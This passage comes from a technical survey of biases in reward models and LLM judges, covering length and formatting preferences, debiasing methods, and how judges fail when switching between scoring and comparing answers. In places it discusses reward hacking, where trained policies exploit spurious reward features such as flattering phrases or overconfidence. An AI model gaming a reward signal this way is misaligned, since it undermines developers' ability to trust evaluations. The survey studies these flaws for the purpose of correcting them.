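For the evaluator in the table, with a difference of 200 tokens, this is 83% − 60%, or 23 points.

### Where the preference comes from

Reward models can learn a length preference from their training pairs. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if the chosen answer is longer in 80% of the pairs, a model can be right 80% of the time by counting tokens. If the longer answer is chosen in 60% of pairs, a model that can tell only which answer is longer minimises its loss by scoring that answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher.

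In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, a widely used collection of human preferences about chat replies. When they used the reward model to score 4,000 answers from a language model, the scores rose strongly with length. They suggest that the people who labelled the data may have tended to choose longer answers.

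Liu and colleagues later found that the chosen answer was longer in about 60% of 700,000 pairs from eight public sources. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found a share of 58% in their test pairs from the helpful and harmless dataset. Both shares are close to the 57% at which the length preference in the example has no effect on average accuracy. A developer who tests a reward model on pairs from the same source may therefore see no sign of the problem.

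Some of the longer answers were probably better, so these shares do not prove that the labels are wrong. The labels alone cannot show how many of the longer answers were chosen because they were better.

### Length and format are different preferences

An evaluator that rejects short answers may object to their format rather than their length. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, built a benchmark that helps to separate the two. M-JudgeBench contains 3,712 pairs of answers to questions about images. In three of its ten parts, one answer is correct, the other is wrong, and their lengths differ greatly:

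- a correct bare answer, such as "Final Answer: X", against wrong reasoning;
- correct short reasoning against wrong long reasoning;
- correct long reasoning against wrong short reasoning.

The table shows the share of pairs in which each judge chose the correct answer. The last column is the fourth column minus the third, so a positive number means the judge favours long reasoning.

| Judge | Bare answer correct | Short reasoning correct | Long reasoning correct | Preference for long reasoning |
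|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.3% | 61.2% | 74.5% | +13 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 20.6% | 47.4% | 72.0% | +25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.4% | 33.5% | 79.4% | +46 |
| GPT-4o | 4.4% | 60.6% | 52.6% | −8 |
| R1-Reward, a trained judge | 5.9% | 44.9% | 62.8% | +18 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.5% | 76.9% | 40.3% | −37 |

The judges seem to penalise an answer for giving no reasons, even though most were told to put the accuracy of the final answer first. Length alone cannot explain these results. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, prefers short reasoning to long reasoning, yet it almost never chooses a bare answer, which is shorter still. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o choose the bare answer equally rarely, although only GPT-4.1 strongly favours long reasoning.

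However, the bare-answer pairs exaggerate this effect. Chen, Yao and colleagues took them only from questions that every answering model had got wrong, so a judge may well make the same mistake and reject the bare answer for that reason rather than because of its format. A fairer test would also compare a correct bare answer with a wrong bare answer to each question. If the judge chose the wrong one there too, it would lack the knowledge to judge either format.

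A high score on bare answers does not guarantee a good judge. LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, an older model, has the highest score on bare answers of the 20 models and settings in the study, at 35.5%, but it scores close to guessing on every other part.

Chen, Yao and colleagues also trained judges on pairs that break the link between length and correctness. A search procedure generated short and long solutions, both correct and wrong, and the researchers paired each kind of correct solution with each kind of wrong one. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B:

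| Training | Bare answer correct | Short reasoning correct | Long reasoning correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.5% | 76.9% | 40.3% |
| 142,000 public pairs | 4.7% | 97.8% | 6.5% |
| public pairs and 13,000 new pairs | 25.8% | 96.6% | 16.0% |
| public pairs, then reinforcement learning with the new pairs | 32.4% | 80.3% | 41.8% |

Training on public pairs alone made the judge choose short reasoning almost every time, whether or not it was correct. The version trained with reinforcement learning did much better on bare answers but preferred short reasoning as strongly as before any training. The benchmark's combined score for length bias rose from 31.5% to 44.0%, mostly because of the improvement on bare answers, which make up about 60% of the pairs in that score.

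Formatting can matter even when two answers have the same content. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), which is not the 2024 paper of the same title, compared answers in plain prose with versions that used markdown, the notation for headings, lists and bold text. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the markdown version 76 percentage points more often than the plain one. The gap was 68 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 10 for GPT-4o. Human readers chose markdown 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Correcting for length would not remove such a preference.

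### Balancing the training pairs

Developers can change the training data so that length no longer predicts which answer wins. The RRM method of Liu and colleagues does this by reusing answers with prompts they were not written for. For each prompt, it takes the chosen and rejected answers of two other prompts at random, which gives four unrelated answers. It then creates 14 new pairs:

- In eight pairs, one of the prompt's own answers competes with an unrelated answer, and the prompt's own answer wins.
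- In six pairs, two unrelated answers compete, and the label is a tie.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and one of the unrelated answers is a long recipe. "Paris" beats the recipe, and so does the rejected answer "Lyon", because it at least addresses the question. If the recipe is paired with an unrelated two-line poem, the label is a tie because neither answers the question. A model that prefers the longer text would get all three comparisons wrong.

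Most of the new pairs are easy, so Liu and colleagues had an ordinary reward model predict the outcome for a random half of them and kept only the pairs where the predicted probability missed the label by at least 0.2. Adding these to the original data gave 2.4 million pairs, in which the chosen answers were no longer systematically longer than the rejected ones.

Liu and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter model with and without the new pairs. The new pairs raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was on difficult chat prompts, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. They suggest that irrelevant features matter less in mathematics and code, so there was less to correct.

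When the two versions each picked the best of 64 answers, the average length of the selected answers fell from 2,992 to 1,770 characters. The share that a judge preferred to GPT-4's answers rose from 57.6% to 63.0%. This gain is more convincing because judges often favour long answers, and the selected answers became much shorter.

The new pairs always include at least one irrelevant answer, so a model could learn to reject irrelevant answers and still use length when both are relevant. The shorter winners suggest that this did not happen much. The pairs labelled as ties, which discourage the shortcut most directly, seem to have added little. When Liu and colleagues left them out, the policy trained with the reward model had a win rate of 43.2% instead of 43.3%.

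### Fitting the length effect and taking it out

Another approach is to estimate length's effect on the score and remove it. Shen and colleagues trained a large and a small model together. They added random noise to the small model's input, which obscures the meaning of a text but leaves its length visible. Training used both models' outputs to predict the labels, which reduced the pressure on the large model to learn what the small one could already explain by length. The researchers then used only the large model for scoring.

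The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token in the answer. ODIN, a method from 2024, instead gives the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and keeps only the quality score. According to Zhao and colleagues, both methods assume that the effect of length is linear.

Their own method, called bias fitting, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, including any length preference it picks up.
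2. Train a small network that sees only the number of tokens in an answer. Its output should correlate as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores.
3. Continue training the reward model on preference pairs, but penalise any correlation between its scores and the small network's output. The two models take turns, with eight training steps each, so that the network can detect any length effect that remains.

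The loss in the third stage is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + |ρ|

where ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the network's output. The network can learn a curve, so the method also works when the effect of length is not a straight line.

Zhao and colleagues compared these methods on the helpful and harmless dataset. The results below are for reward models based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The length bias is calculated from the two columns before it.

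| Reward model | All pairs | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 33 points |
| fixed penalty per token | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% | 28 points |
| ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 20 points |
| bias fitting | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 3 points |

Comparing these models by overall accuracy would miss the main difference between them, because accuracy barely changes from row to row while the length bias falls from 33 points to 3. With another base model, Qwen2.5-7B, bias fitting lowered the length bias from 24 points to 8 and overall accuracy by only 0.4 points.

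The fitted curve also shows why a fixed penalty per token can go wrong. Scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.3 points per 100 tokens because that is right for short answers. If the curve is flat beyond 100 tokens, an answer of 1,100 tokens loses 3 points more than one of 100 tokens, although its extra length had given it almost no unfair advantage. The curve comes from chat replies, so it does not show how a reward model would treat reports of 10,000 tokens.

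### Making scores independent of length

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add a penalty whenever answers of different lengths receive different scores on the whole. They sort the answers into bins by length and compare the distribution of scores in every pair of bins. The comparison uses *maximum mean discrepancy*, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The reward model minimises

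loss = preference loss + λ × sum of the discrepancies between bins

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Unlike a comparison of averages, this measure also detects differences in the spread or shape of the scores.

The method has two variants, which treat a real advantage of long answers differently. Suppose 60% of the answers in a long bin are chosen, compared with 40% in a short bin, and the model scores chosen answers 1 and rejected answers −1 at every length. The average score is then 0.2 in the long bin and −0.2 in the short bin. The *unconditional* variant penalises this difference, even though the model treats long and short answers alike. The *conditional* variant compares chosen answers only with other chosen answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected answers, so it applies no penalty.

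The conditional variant depends more on the labels. If people chose some long answers merely for their length, the variant still pushes the model to score them as highly as short answers chosen for their quality.

Wang and colleagues tested both variants by training language models with the resulting rewards. At similar lengths, the trained models won more comparisons than models trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. A larger λ also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. The paper shows these results only in graphs.

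Its numerical results for other unwanted features suggest that neither variant is always better. In one dataset, the researchers had added "Yes, you are right." mostly to chosen answers. After training with an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of the test prompts. The unconditional variant reduced this to 63% and the conditional one to 20%. But a strong correction can also remove information that the model needs. In another test, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the unwanted features were topics such as music or acting. On reviews that mentioned the topic, the conditional variant lowered accuracy from 72–76% to 56–61%, while the unconditional variant raised it to 86–89%.

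Wang and colleagues derive the penalty by assuming that any quality of an answer that isn't affected by its length is also statistically independent of its length. Under this assumption, an evaluator that ignores length gives scores that are independent of length. The assumption fails in the two-bin example because the long answers are better on average. Even where it holds, independent scores do not prove that an evaluator ignores length. The evaluator could overrate long answers to one kind of prompt and underrate them for another, and the errors could cancel out.

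### Adjusting scores after training

When a developer cannot retrain the evaluator, for example because it is a commercial model, *length-controlled scoring* can correct the results. AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark in which a judge compares the tested model's answers with those of GPT-4, uses a statistical model to predict the verdicts from several variables, including the difference in length. It then estimates how often the tested model would win if the answers were equally long. In the earlier example, a better answer that is 200 tokens shorter wins 60% of the time, and setting the length difference to zero would raise this to 73%.

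The correction can reverse a ranking. Liu and colleagues trained one policy with an ordinary reward model and another with ODIN:

| Reward model used in training | Average answer length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 2,416 characters | 41.1% | 33.5% |
| ODIN | 1,559 characters | 37.1% | 48.3% |

Which policy is better depends on whether the judge was wrong to favour longer answers. If the longer answers won because they were more complete, the length-controlled win rate removes part of a real advantage. Developers should report both the raw and the length-controlled win rates.

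A similar correction can be applied to a reward model's individual scores. According to Zhao and colleagues, one method estimates the effect of length from answers of similar length and removes it from the score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) extends test-time correction to formatting. It measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text.

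A correction can also strengthen the length preference of a model that hardly needs correcting. *One Bias After Another* (2026) corrected the scores of reward models whose developers had already trained them to avoid a length preference. The rank correlation between score and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44 in one of the paper's four results and did not change significantly in the other three. The length preference is therefore worth measuring both before and after a correction.

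### When another preference takes over

Removing an evaluator's preference for length does not guarantee that it will judge answers on quality, because it can also favour other features that long answers may have, such as a more confident tone or more agreement with the user. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with rewards from a larger reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and repeated each setting four times.

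The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused both changes.

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the training pressure moved from length to confidence. Another possible explanation is that a short answer has less room for caveats and reasoning towards the right fact. The two explanations need different remedies, because a correction for confidence would not restore reasoning the model had left out.

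In either case, a fixed test set can miss the problem, because its answers predate the correction and the corrected evaluator may favour a kind of answer that is rare among them. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction succeeded, shifted the preference elsewhere or went too far. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart.

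One recommendation is to use the corrected evaluator to select the best of many answers from at least two language models, or to use it in training. The developer then checks whether the resulting answers have changed in length, confidence, agreement with the user or correctness.

### When the longer answer deserves to win

The main objection to all these corrections is that detail often makes an answer better. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to rate thorough explanations with supporting evidence above brief, vague ones, and that users sometimes ask for long answers. Graders of research reports explicitly award marks for coverage, so the better report is often longer.

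The simple model shows what happens if a developer removes all correlation between score and length. Suppose that quality itself rises by k points per 100 tokens on average. The score then rises by

a × k + b

per 100 tokens, where only b is a mistake. With a = 1, k = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the total is 0.5. A correction that removes all of it subtracts 0.2 too much and leaves an evaluator that penalises length. If two answers are equally good, the one that is 200 tokens longer now wins only 40% of the time.

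The measure of length bias has the same weakness. If longer answers are usually better, the pairs in which the shorter one wins tend to be closer in quality and harder to judge. Even an evaluator with no length preference would then be less accurate on those pairs, so an accuracy gap of zero is not always the right target.

To separate a merit from a mistake, a developer needs pairs in which length and quality do not change together. An evaluator that always picked the longer answer would get these results:

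| Test pair | Right verdict | Result of always picking the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| an answer and a padded version of it | tie, or the original | always picks the padding |
| a complete answer and a version cut short | the complete answer | 100% correct |
| a good and a poor answer of equal length | the good answer | no better than guessing |
| a correct brief answer and a wrong long one | the brief answer | 0% correct |

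The most direct test of length preference is to compare an answer with a padded version that adds nothing of value. Soumik tested five judges on 50 such pairs, in which the padded version was about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs the standard error can be as high as 0.14, so only the first two scores clearly differ from zero. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also found that judges of answers about images tend to prefer wordier versions with the same meaning, and that wordiness affected them more than the order of the answers.

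Soumik tested five judges on 25 pairs in which one version of the answer had been cut short, and each judge chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of pairs. Soumik concludes that the preferences on padded pairs cannot come from length alone. This does not follow for the judges that favour padding, because always picking the longer version would also give 100%. The result is more informative for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which showed no clear preference for padding but still chose complete answers over truncated ones.

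Pairs of equally long answers show whether an evaluator can judge quality without length as a cue. Together with padded pairs, they also allow a rough estimate of a and b. If a share p of the verdicts favours one answer, the score difference is ln(p / (1 − p)). For example, if answers that experts rate one point higher beat equally long ones 73% of the time, the score difference is about 1, so a is about 1. If an answer with 200 tokens of padding beats the original 65% of the time, the difference is about 0.6, so b is about 0.3 per 100 tokens.

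A developer can use these tests to choose the strength of a correction, such as λ or the penalty per token. The correction should be just strong enough that padded answers no longer win, while answers with useful extra detail still beat thinner ones. Because the effect of length is not linear, the developer needs test pairs at every length the evaluator will judge. Zhao and colleagues tested their corrected reward models on replies that averaged under 300 tokens, so a setting that works there may be wrong for longer answers such as reports.

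## Switching between comparing answers, scoring them and picking the best of several

A judge that reliably picks the better of two answers can fail when a developer asks it to score one answer or pick the best of four, even if the answers stay the same. One reason is that a judge trained only to write "A" or "B" may keep doing so when prompted for a number. The other is that scoring an answer requires a stable standard for what separates a 6 from a 7. Training on comparisons doesn't supply that standard, because comparing two answers only requires detecting a difference between them.

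A developer can detect the first failure by counting the outputs without a valid verdict. The second is harder to detect because the judge returns a well-formed number that means little.

### Four judges tested on each other's tasks

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four early judges on each other's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to score one answer, and Auto-J to do both. They changed each judge's usual prompt as little as possible to fit the new task. The table gives accuracy for the comparison tests and correlation with the reference scores for the scoring test.

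| Judge | Trained to | JudgeLM's test (comparing) | PandaLM's test (comparing) | Prometheus's test (scoring) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | compare | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM | compare | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J | compare and score | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus, comparing directly | score | 24.6% | 29.0% | – |
| Prometheus, scoring each answer | score | 54.2% | 45.3% | 0.86 |
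| GPT-4 | no special training | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 |

To compare two answers directly, Prometheus had to read both and return two whole numbers from 1 to 5. Its accuracy on JudgeLM's test more than doubled when the researchers used it to score each answer separately and then compared the scores themselves. The model was the same, so much of the original failure came from the protocol. The remaining gap to JudgeLM may exist because JudgeLM had trained on data like that in the test, and because two scores on a five-point scale are often equal.

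Performance dropped less on new data than under a new protocol. JudgeLM did almost as well on PandaLM's test as PandaLM itself, but both were poor at scoring. Auto-J was the only one of the four to get reasonable results on every test, which suggests that training on both protocols helps. However, Auto-J's size may also have contributed, since it has 13 billion parameters and JudgeLM and PandaLM have 7 billion.

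### Do trained judges become classifiers?

Huang, Qu and colleagues conclude that special training turns a judge into a *task-specific classifier*, a model that sorts one kind of input into a fixed set of verdicts and no longer follows general instructions. They trained three models on the same judging data. The first wrote its verdict as text, the second was the same language model with an added output layer for the verdict, and the third was DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that cannot write text. The three models scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, and their verdicts matched each other much more closely than they matched GPT-4's.

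This experiment shows that the test doesn't require the ability to write text, but not that the first model had lost that ability. Three models trained on the same labels would also be expected to agree. On Auto-J's test, DeBERTa scored 31.7%, against 47.6% for the model that wrote text. The researchers suggest that many of the test inputs exceeded DeBERTa's limit of 512 tokens.

Changing the instructions tests the thesis more directly. When the researchers told JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both kept to their original output format. A prompt about factual accuracy made little difference to Auto-J, which scored 58.3% with it and 59.6% with its usual prompt on one set of questions. But on a comparison test about safety, a prompt that asked for the safer answer raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so it had not stopped following instructions altogether.

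The evidence from later judges is also mixed. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tried prompts that asked a judge to return only a number, or only "yes" or "no". Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter successor to Prometheus, did not follow these prompts and scored close to zero. Selene-1, a 70-billion-parameter judge, averaged 82% on ten sets of answer pairs when the researchers calculated its scores from its output probabilities. This was the best average in the study, so special training doesn't always make a judge inflexible.

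Prometheus 2 was made by merging a model trained to score answers with one trained to compare them, but this training did not generalise to a third form of output. Its internal activations still held information about answer quality. A simple classifier that Girrbach and colleagues trained on these activations averaged 73% on the same pairs, compared with 66% for the scores that Prometheus 2 wrote out under a familiar prompt. Part of the gain may come from the preference data used to train the classifier.

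The thesis therefore holds for some judges, especially small ones trained on a single prompt, but it does not hold in general, so developers have to test the exact model and prompt they plan to use.

Huang, Qu and colleagues suggest using a narrow judge only where it is confident and sending the other cases to a general model. To estimate confidence, they measured how widely the judge spread its probability over possible next words and subtracted the same measure for the model before judge training. When GPT-4 judged the half of the cases where JudgeLM was less confident, the average on four comparison tests rose from 69.7% for JudgeLM alone to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% for GPT-4 alone. Sending a random half to GPT-4 would have given about 74.3%, so choosing by confidence added roughly three points. All four tests used comparisons, so they do not show whether low confidence would also reveal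 an unfamiliar protocol.

### Invalid verdicts on long answers

The problem with output formats remained two years later. Huang, He and colleagues tested three specially trained judges on the parts of Long-form RewardBench that have one good answer and three worse ones. The judges either scored each answer separately or saw all four and picked the best.

| Judge | Invalid when scoring | Invalid when picking | Score when scoring | Score when picking |
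|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1-Mini, 8 billion parameters | 71.2% | 7.9% | 25.6% | 57.3% |
| RISE-Judge, 32 billion parameters | 46.7% | 23.3% | 37.1% | 51.6% |
| Skywork-Critic, 8 billion parameters | 73.9% | 68.8% | 24.3% | 25.1% |

The researchers explain that most such judges have adapted too closely to comparing pairs. Selene-1-Mini handled the change from two answers to four quite well but usually failed to return a valid score. However, Girrbach and colleagues obtained usable scores from it for most of their answer pairs, using the Prometheus scoring prompt. It may have failed on Long-form RewardBench because of the different prompt, the length of the answers or both.

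It is hard to tell how good the valid verdicts were. If invalid outputs counted as wrong, and the last column covered the same samples as the invalid rate, Skywork-Critic would have been right in about 80% of its valid choices, which is higher than the best model's overall score on the benchmark. The score may include the mathematics part, where the judge only had to compare two answers. Developers should report invalid outputs separately, as with the failed verdicts in LongJudgeBench.

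### How ties lower the results of scoring

General models rarely have trouble with the output format, but they also did worse on Long-form RewardBench when they scored answers separately.

| Judge | Picking the best answer | Scoring each answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.6% | 53.1% | −21.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6% | 40.8% | −32.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.2% | 36.7% | −32.5 |
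| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0% | 29.2% | −39.8 |
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 41.1% | −19.8 |

Huang, He and colleagues attribute the difference to ties. A judge that scores answers separately often gives several of them the same score, and the benchmark counts a tie for first place as an error. Ties can't occur when the judge has to pick one answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right only 6.8% of the time on answers based on retrieved documents, where guessing would give 25%. Ties or missing scores must explain most of this shortfall, unless the model strongly preferred the worse answers.

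Suppose that a judge gives the good answer the highest score outright in 45% of samples. The good answer shares first place with one other in 20%, with two others in 10% and with all three in 5%. The benchmark would report 45%. If the developer broke ties at random, the judge would pick the good answer in

45% + 20%/2 + 10%/3 + 5%/4 ≈ 60%

of samples. About 15 points of the apparent loss would then come from the counting rule. The other part of the loss is real, because a judge that ties two answers has failed to tell the user which is better. Long-form RewardBench does not report how often each judge tied, so nobody can divide GPT-4.1's 21.5 points in this way.

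Girrbach and colleagues provide the missing figures for shorter answers. They had 12 judges score both answers in pairs where GPT-4 had already picked the better one, then counted how often the preferred answer scored higher and how often it scored at least as high. The other columns can be calculated from these two numbers.

| Judge and scale | Right | Tied | Wrong | Right if ties are broken at random |
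|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 74.8% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 51.2% |

The longer scale reduced ties for both judges, but only Llama became more useful. InternLM's share of correct verdicts doubled, but its share of wrong ones more than doubled, so it was still close to guessing. A developer who counts ties as errors could mistake InternLM's result for a large improvement.

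### When a comparison recovers what the score hides

A judge asked to score on a fine scale may still give coarse scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to score four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs.

Landesberg measured how much the scores helped in choosing an answer:

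recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best picks − quality of random picks)

A recovery of 0% means the judge does no better than choosing at random, and 100% means it always finds the best answer. GPT-5's scores gave a recovery of 21%. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The usual check, which correlates GPT-5's scores with the reference scores over all answers, would have missed this. That correlation was 0.47, which many developers would accept. But most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, because some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. Agreement about which prompts are difficult does not help a developer choose among answers to the same prompt, and within a single prompt the correlation was only 0.27.

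To find out whether GPT-5 could not see the differences or only failed to express them, Landesberg asked it to compare 7,000 pairs directly.

| | Tied | Right when not tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each answer | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Comparing the two | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5's scores were tied although the reference labels favoured one answer. When it compared the answers directly, it gave a preference in almost all of these pairs and agreed with the labels 78.5% of the time. Direct comparison therefore detected many differences that the scores missed. These figures somewhat overstate how well it does so, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

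Better judges lose less when they score answers. On a sample of 500 prompts, recovery with scores alone was 69% for GPT-5.2, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Comparisons can also produce ties. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had language models compare text passages by their relevance to a search query, and counted a pair as a tie if the model's preference changed with the order of the passages. One model, Gemma, tied 43.7% of the pairs and picked the wrong passage in only 5.9%, so its main weakness was that it often could not tell the passages apart.

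### Calculating a finer score from probabilities

A judge often has a preference between two answers to which it gives the same whole number. A developer can recover it by using the probability that the judge assigns to each possible score k, instead of only the most likely one:

weighted score = sum of k × P(k)

Suppose the judge gives the scores 7, 8 and 9 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for one answer, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for another. It would most often write 8 for both, but the probability-weighted scores are 8.2 and 7.7. Su and colleagues used the same idea on a shorter scale for their graded verdicts on short factual answers.

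Girrbach and colleagues compared weighted scores with written scores from 1 to 10 on the ten sets of answer pairs, breaking ties at random.

| Judge | Written score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Selene-1, 70 billion parameters | 78% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74% | 64% |

Weighted scores also helped two of the judges rank 22 answers to one prompt. The rank correlation with GPT-5-Mini's ranking rose from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama and from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene-1, but fell from 0.40 to −0.15 for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B's probabilities were therefore misleading, even though its written scores were usable.

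Weighted scores also do not vary between runs. With ordinary sampling, even the most consistent judges wrote their most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time. But the method needs access to the model's probabilities. The judges in this experiment also gave their scores without reasoning first, so a developer who relies on the judge's reasoning would have to test the method again.

### Turning scores into comparisons and back

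A developer can use any judge that scores answers to compare them too, as with Prometheus, by scoring each answer separately and picking the one with the higher score. This takes one call per answer and removes any effect of answer order, but it leaves a tie whenever two answers get the same score.

A judge that compares two answers at a time can pick the best of n by comparing every pair and choosing the answer that wins most often. This takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, or 6 for 4 answers and 120 for 16. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number. A knockout tournament needs only n − 1 calls, but a single mistake can eliminate the best answer.

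The comparisons may also contradict each other. *TrustJudge* (2025) found cases in which a judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Each answer then wins once, so counting wins does not identify the best one. In other cases, the judge called A and B equal, and B and C equal, but A and C different. Most of these contradictions involved ties. The paper also found judges that preferred an answer they had scored lower.

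It is therefore uncertain whether comparisons help when choosing among four answers, even if the judge does well on pairs. When Landesberg combined the available comparisons, recovery rose from 21% to 51%, but hardly any prompts had comparisons for all six pairs. In a stricter test that used every pair and accounted for the tokens used, comparing did worse than scoring for GPT-4.1-mini and, in a small trial, for GPT-5.

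A report that beats another may still be poor. To turn comparisons into absolute scores, the judge therefore needs to compare each report with an answer of known quality, such as the reference reports that Du and colleagues used.

A judge can also see two answers at once and grade each separately. *MENLO* (2025), which covers how natural answers sound in 47 languages, found that judges did substantially better this way than when they graded one answer at a time. It then trained judges to give five-point grades to answers in pairs, and included each pair in both orders so that position would not affect the grades. Grading in pairs lets the judge compare answers while keeping an absolute scale, but both answers have to fit in the prompt, which becomes a problem with long reports.

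### Adding comparisons to the training of a scoring judge

Training on comparisons can also improve a judge that will only score single answers. *Pair2Score* (2026) proposes a two-stage method for essay grading. The model first learns which of two essays is better, then uses that training to predict grades. The method derives the comparisons from the same human grades used in the second stage, so it needs no new labels.

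Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, create new answers instead. Their judge has to decide whether an answer meets a criterion, such as being free of hallucinations. Ordinary training examples differ in topic, style and length as well as in the label, so a small model may not learn which difference matters. The method therefore adds a *counterfactual*, a second answer to the same prompt that should get the opposite label:

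1. DeepSeek-V3.2 reads a labelled answer and writes the counterfactual.
2. DeepSeek-R1 compares the two answers in both orders. The pair stays only if it picks the expected answer both times.
3. The judge trains on the original examples and on the pairs together, and writes a short explanation before each verdict.

In one example, the prompt asks how to pickpocket a stranger. The original answer gives advice, and the counterfactual refuses.

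The researchers trained Qwen3-8B separately for each of six criteria and tested it only on single answers. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

| Criterion | Untrained | Single answers only | Pairs only | Merged models | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads as written by a person | 64.0 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| No criminal content | 67.5 | 89.4 | 68.3 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
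| No harmful content | 76.4 | 88.6 | 79.7 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| No hallucination | 88.7 | 94.9 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 99.6 |
| Faithful tool parameters | 71.6 | 88.8 | 70.4 | 86.6 | 89.9 |
| Correct answer | 78.5 | 94.5 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Average | 74.5 | 87.9 | 75.9 | 86.6 | 90.4 |

Training on the pairs as well as the single answers gained 2.5 points on average. Training on the pairs alone helped little, and on tool parameters the judge did slightly worse than before training. A judge can learn which of two answers is better without learning how good an answer must be to pass.

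The pairs also hurt performance when the researchers averaged the weights of a model trained on single answers and one trained on pairs. The merged model did worse than the single-answer model on four of the six criteria. Its average score fell as the pair-trained model's share of the merge rose, from 86.6 at one quarter to 81.3 at three quarters.

Zangooei and colleagues explain the difference by how strongly each kind of data constrains the model. Take a single parameter whose best value is θ₁ for single answers and θ₂ for pairs. Let h₁ and h₂ be the curvatures of the two losses, which describe how steeply each loss rises away from its best value. If single answers make up a share w of the training data, joint training arrives at approximately

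θ = (w·h₁·θ₁ + (1 − w)·h₂·θ₂) / (w·h₁ + (1 − w)·h₂)

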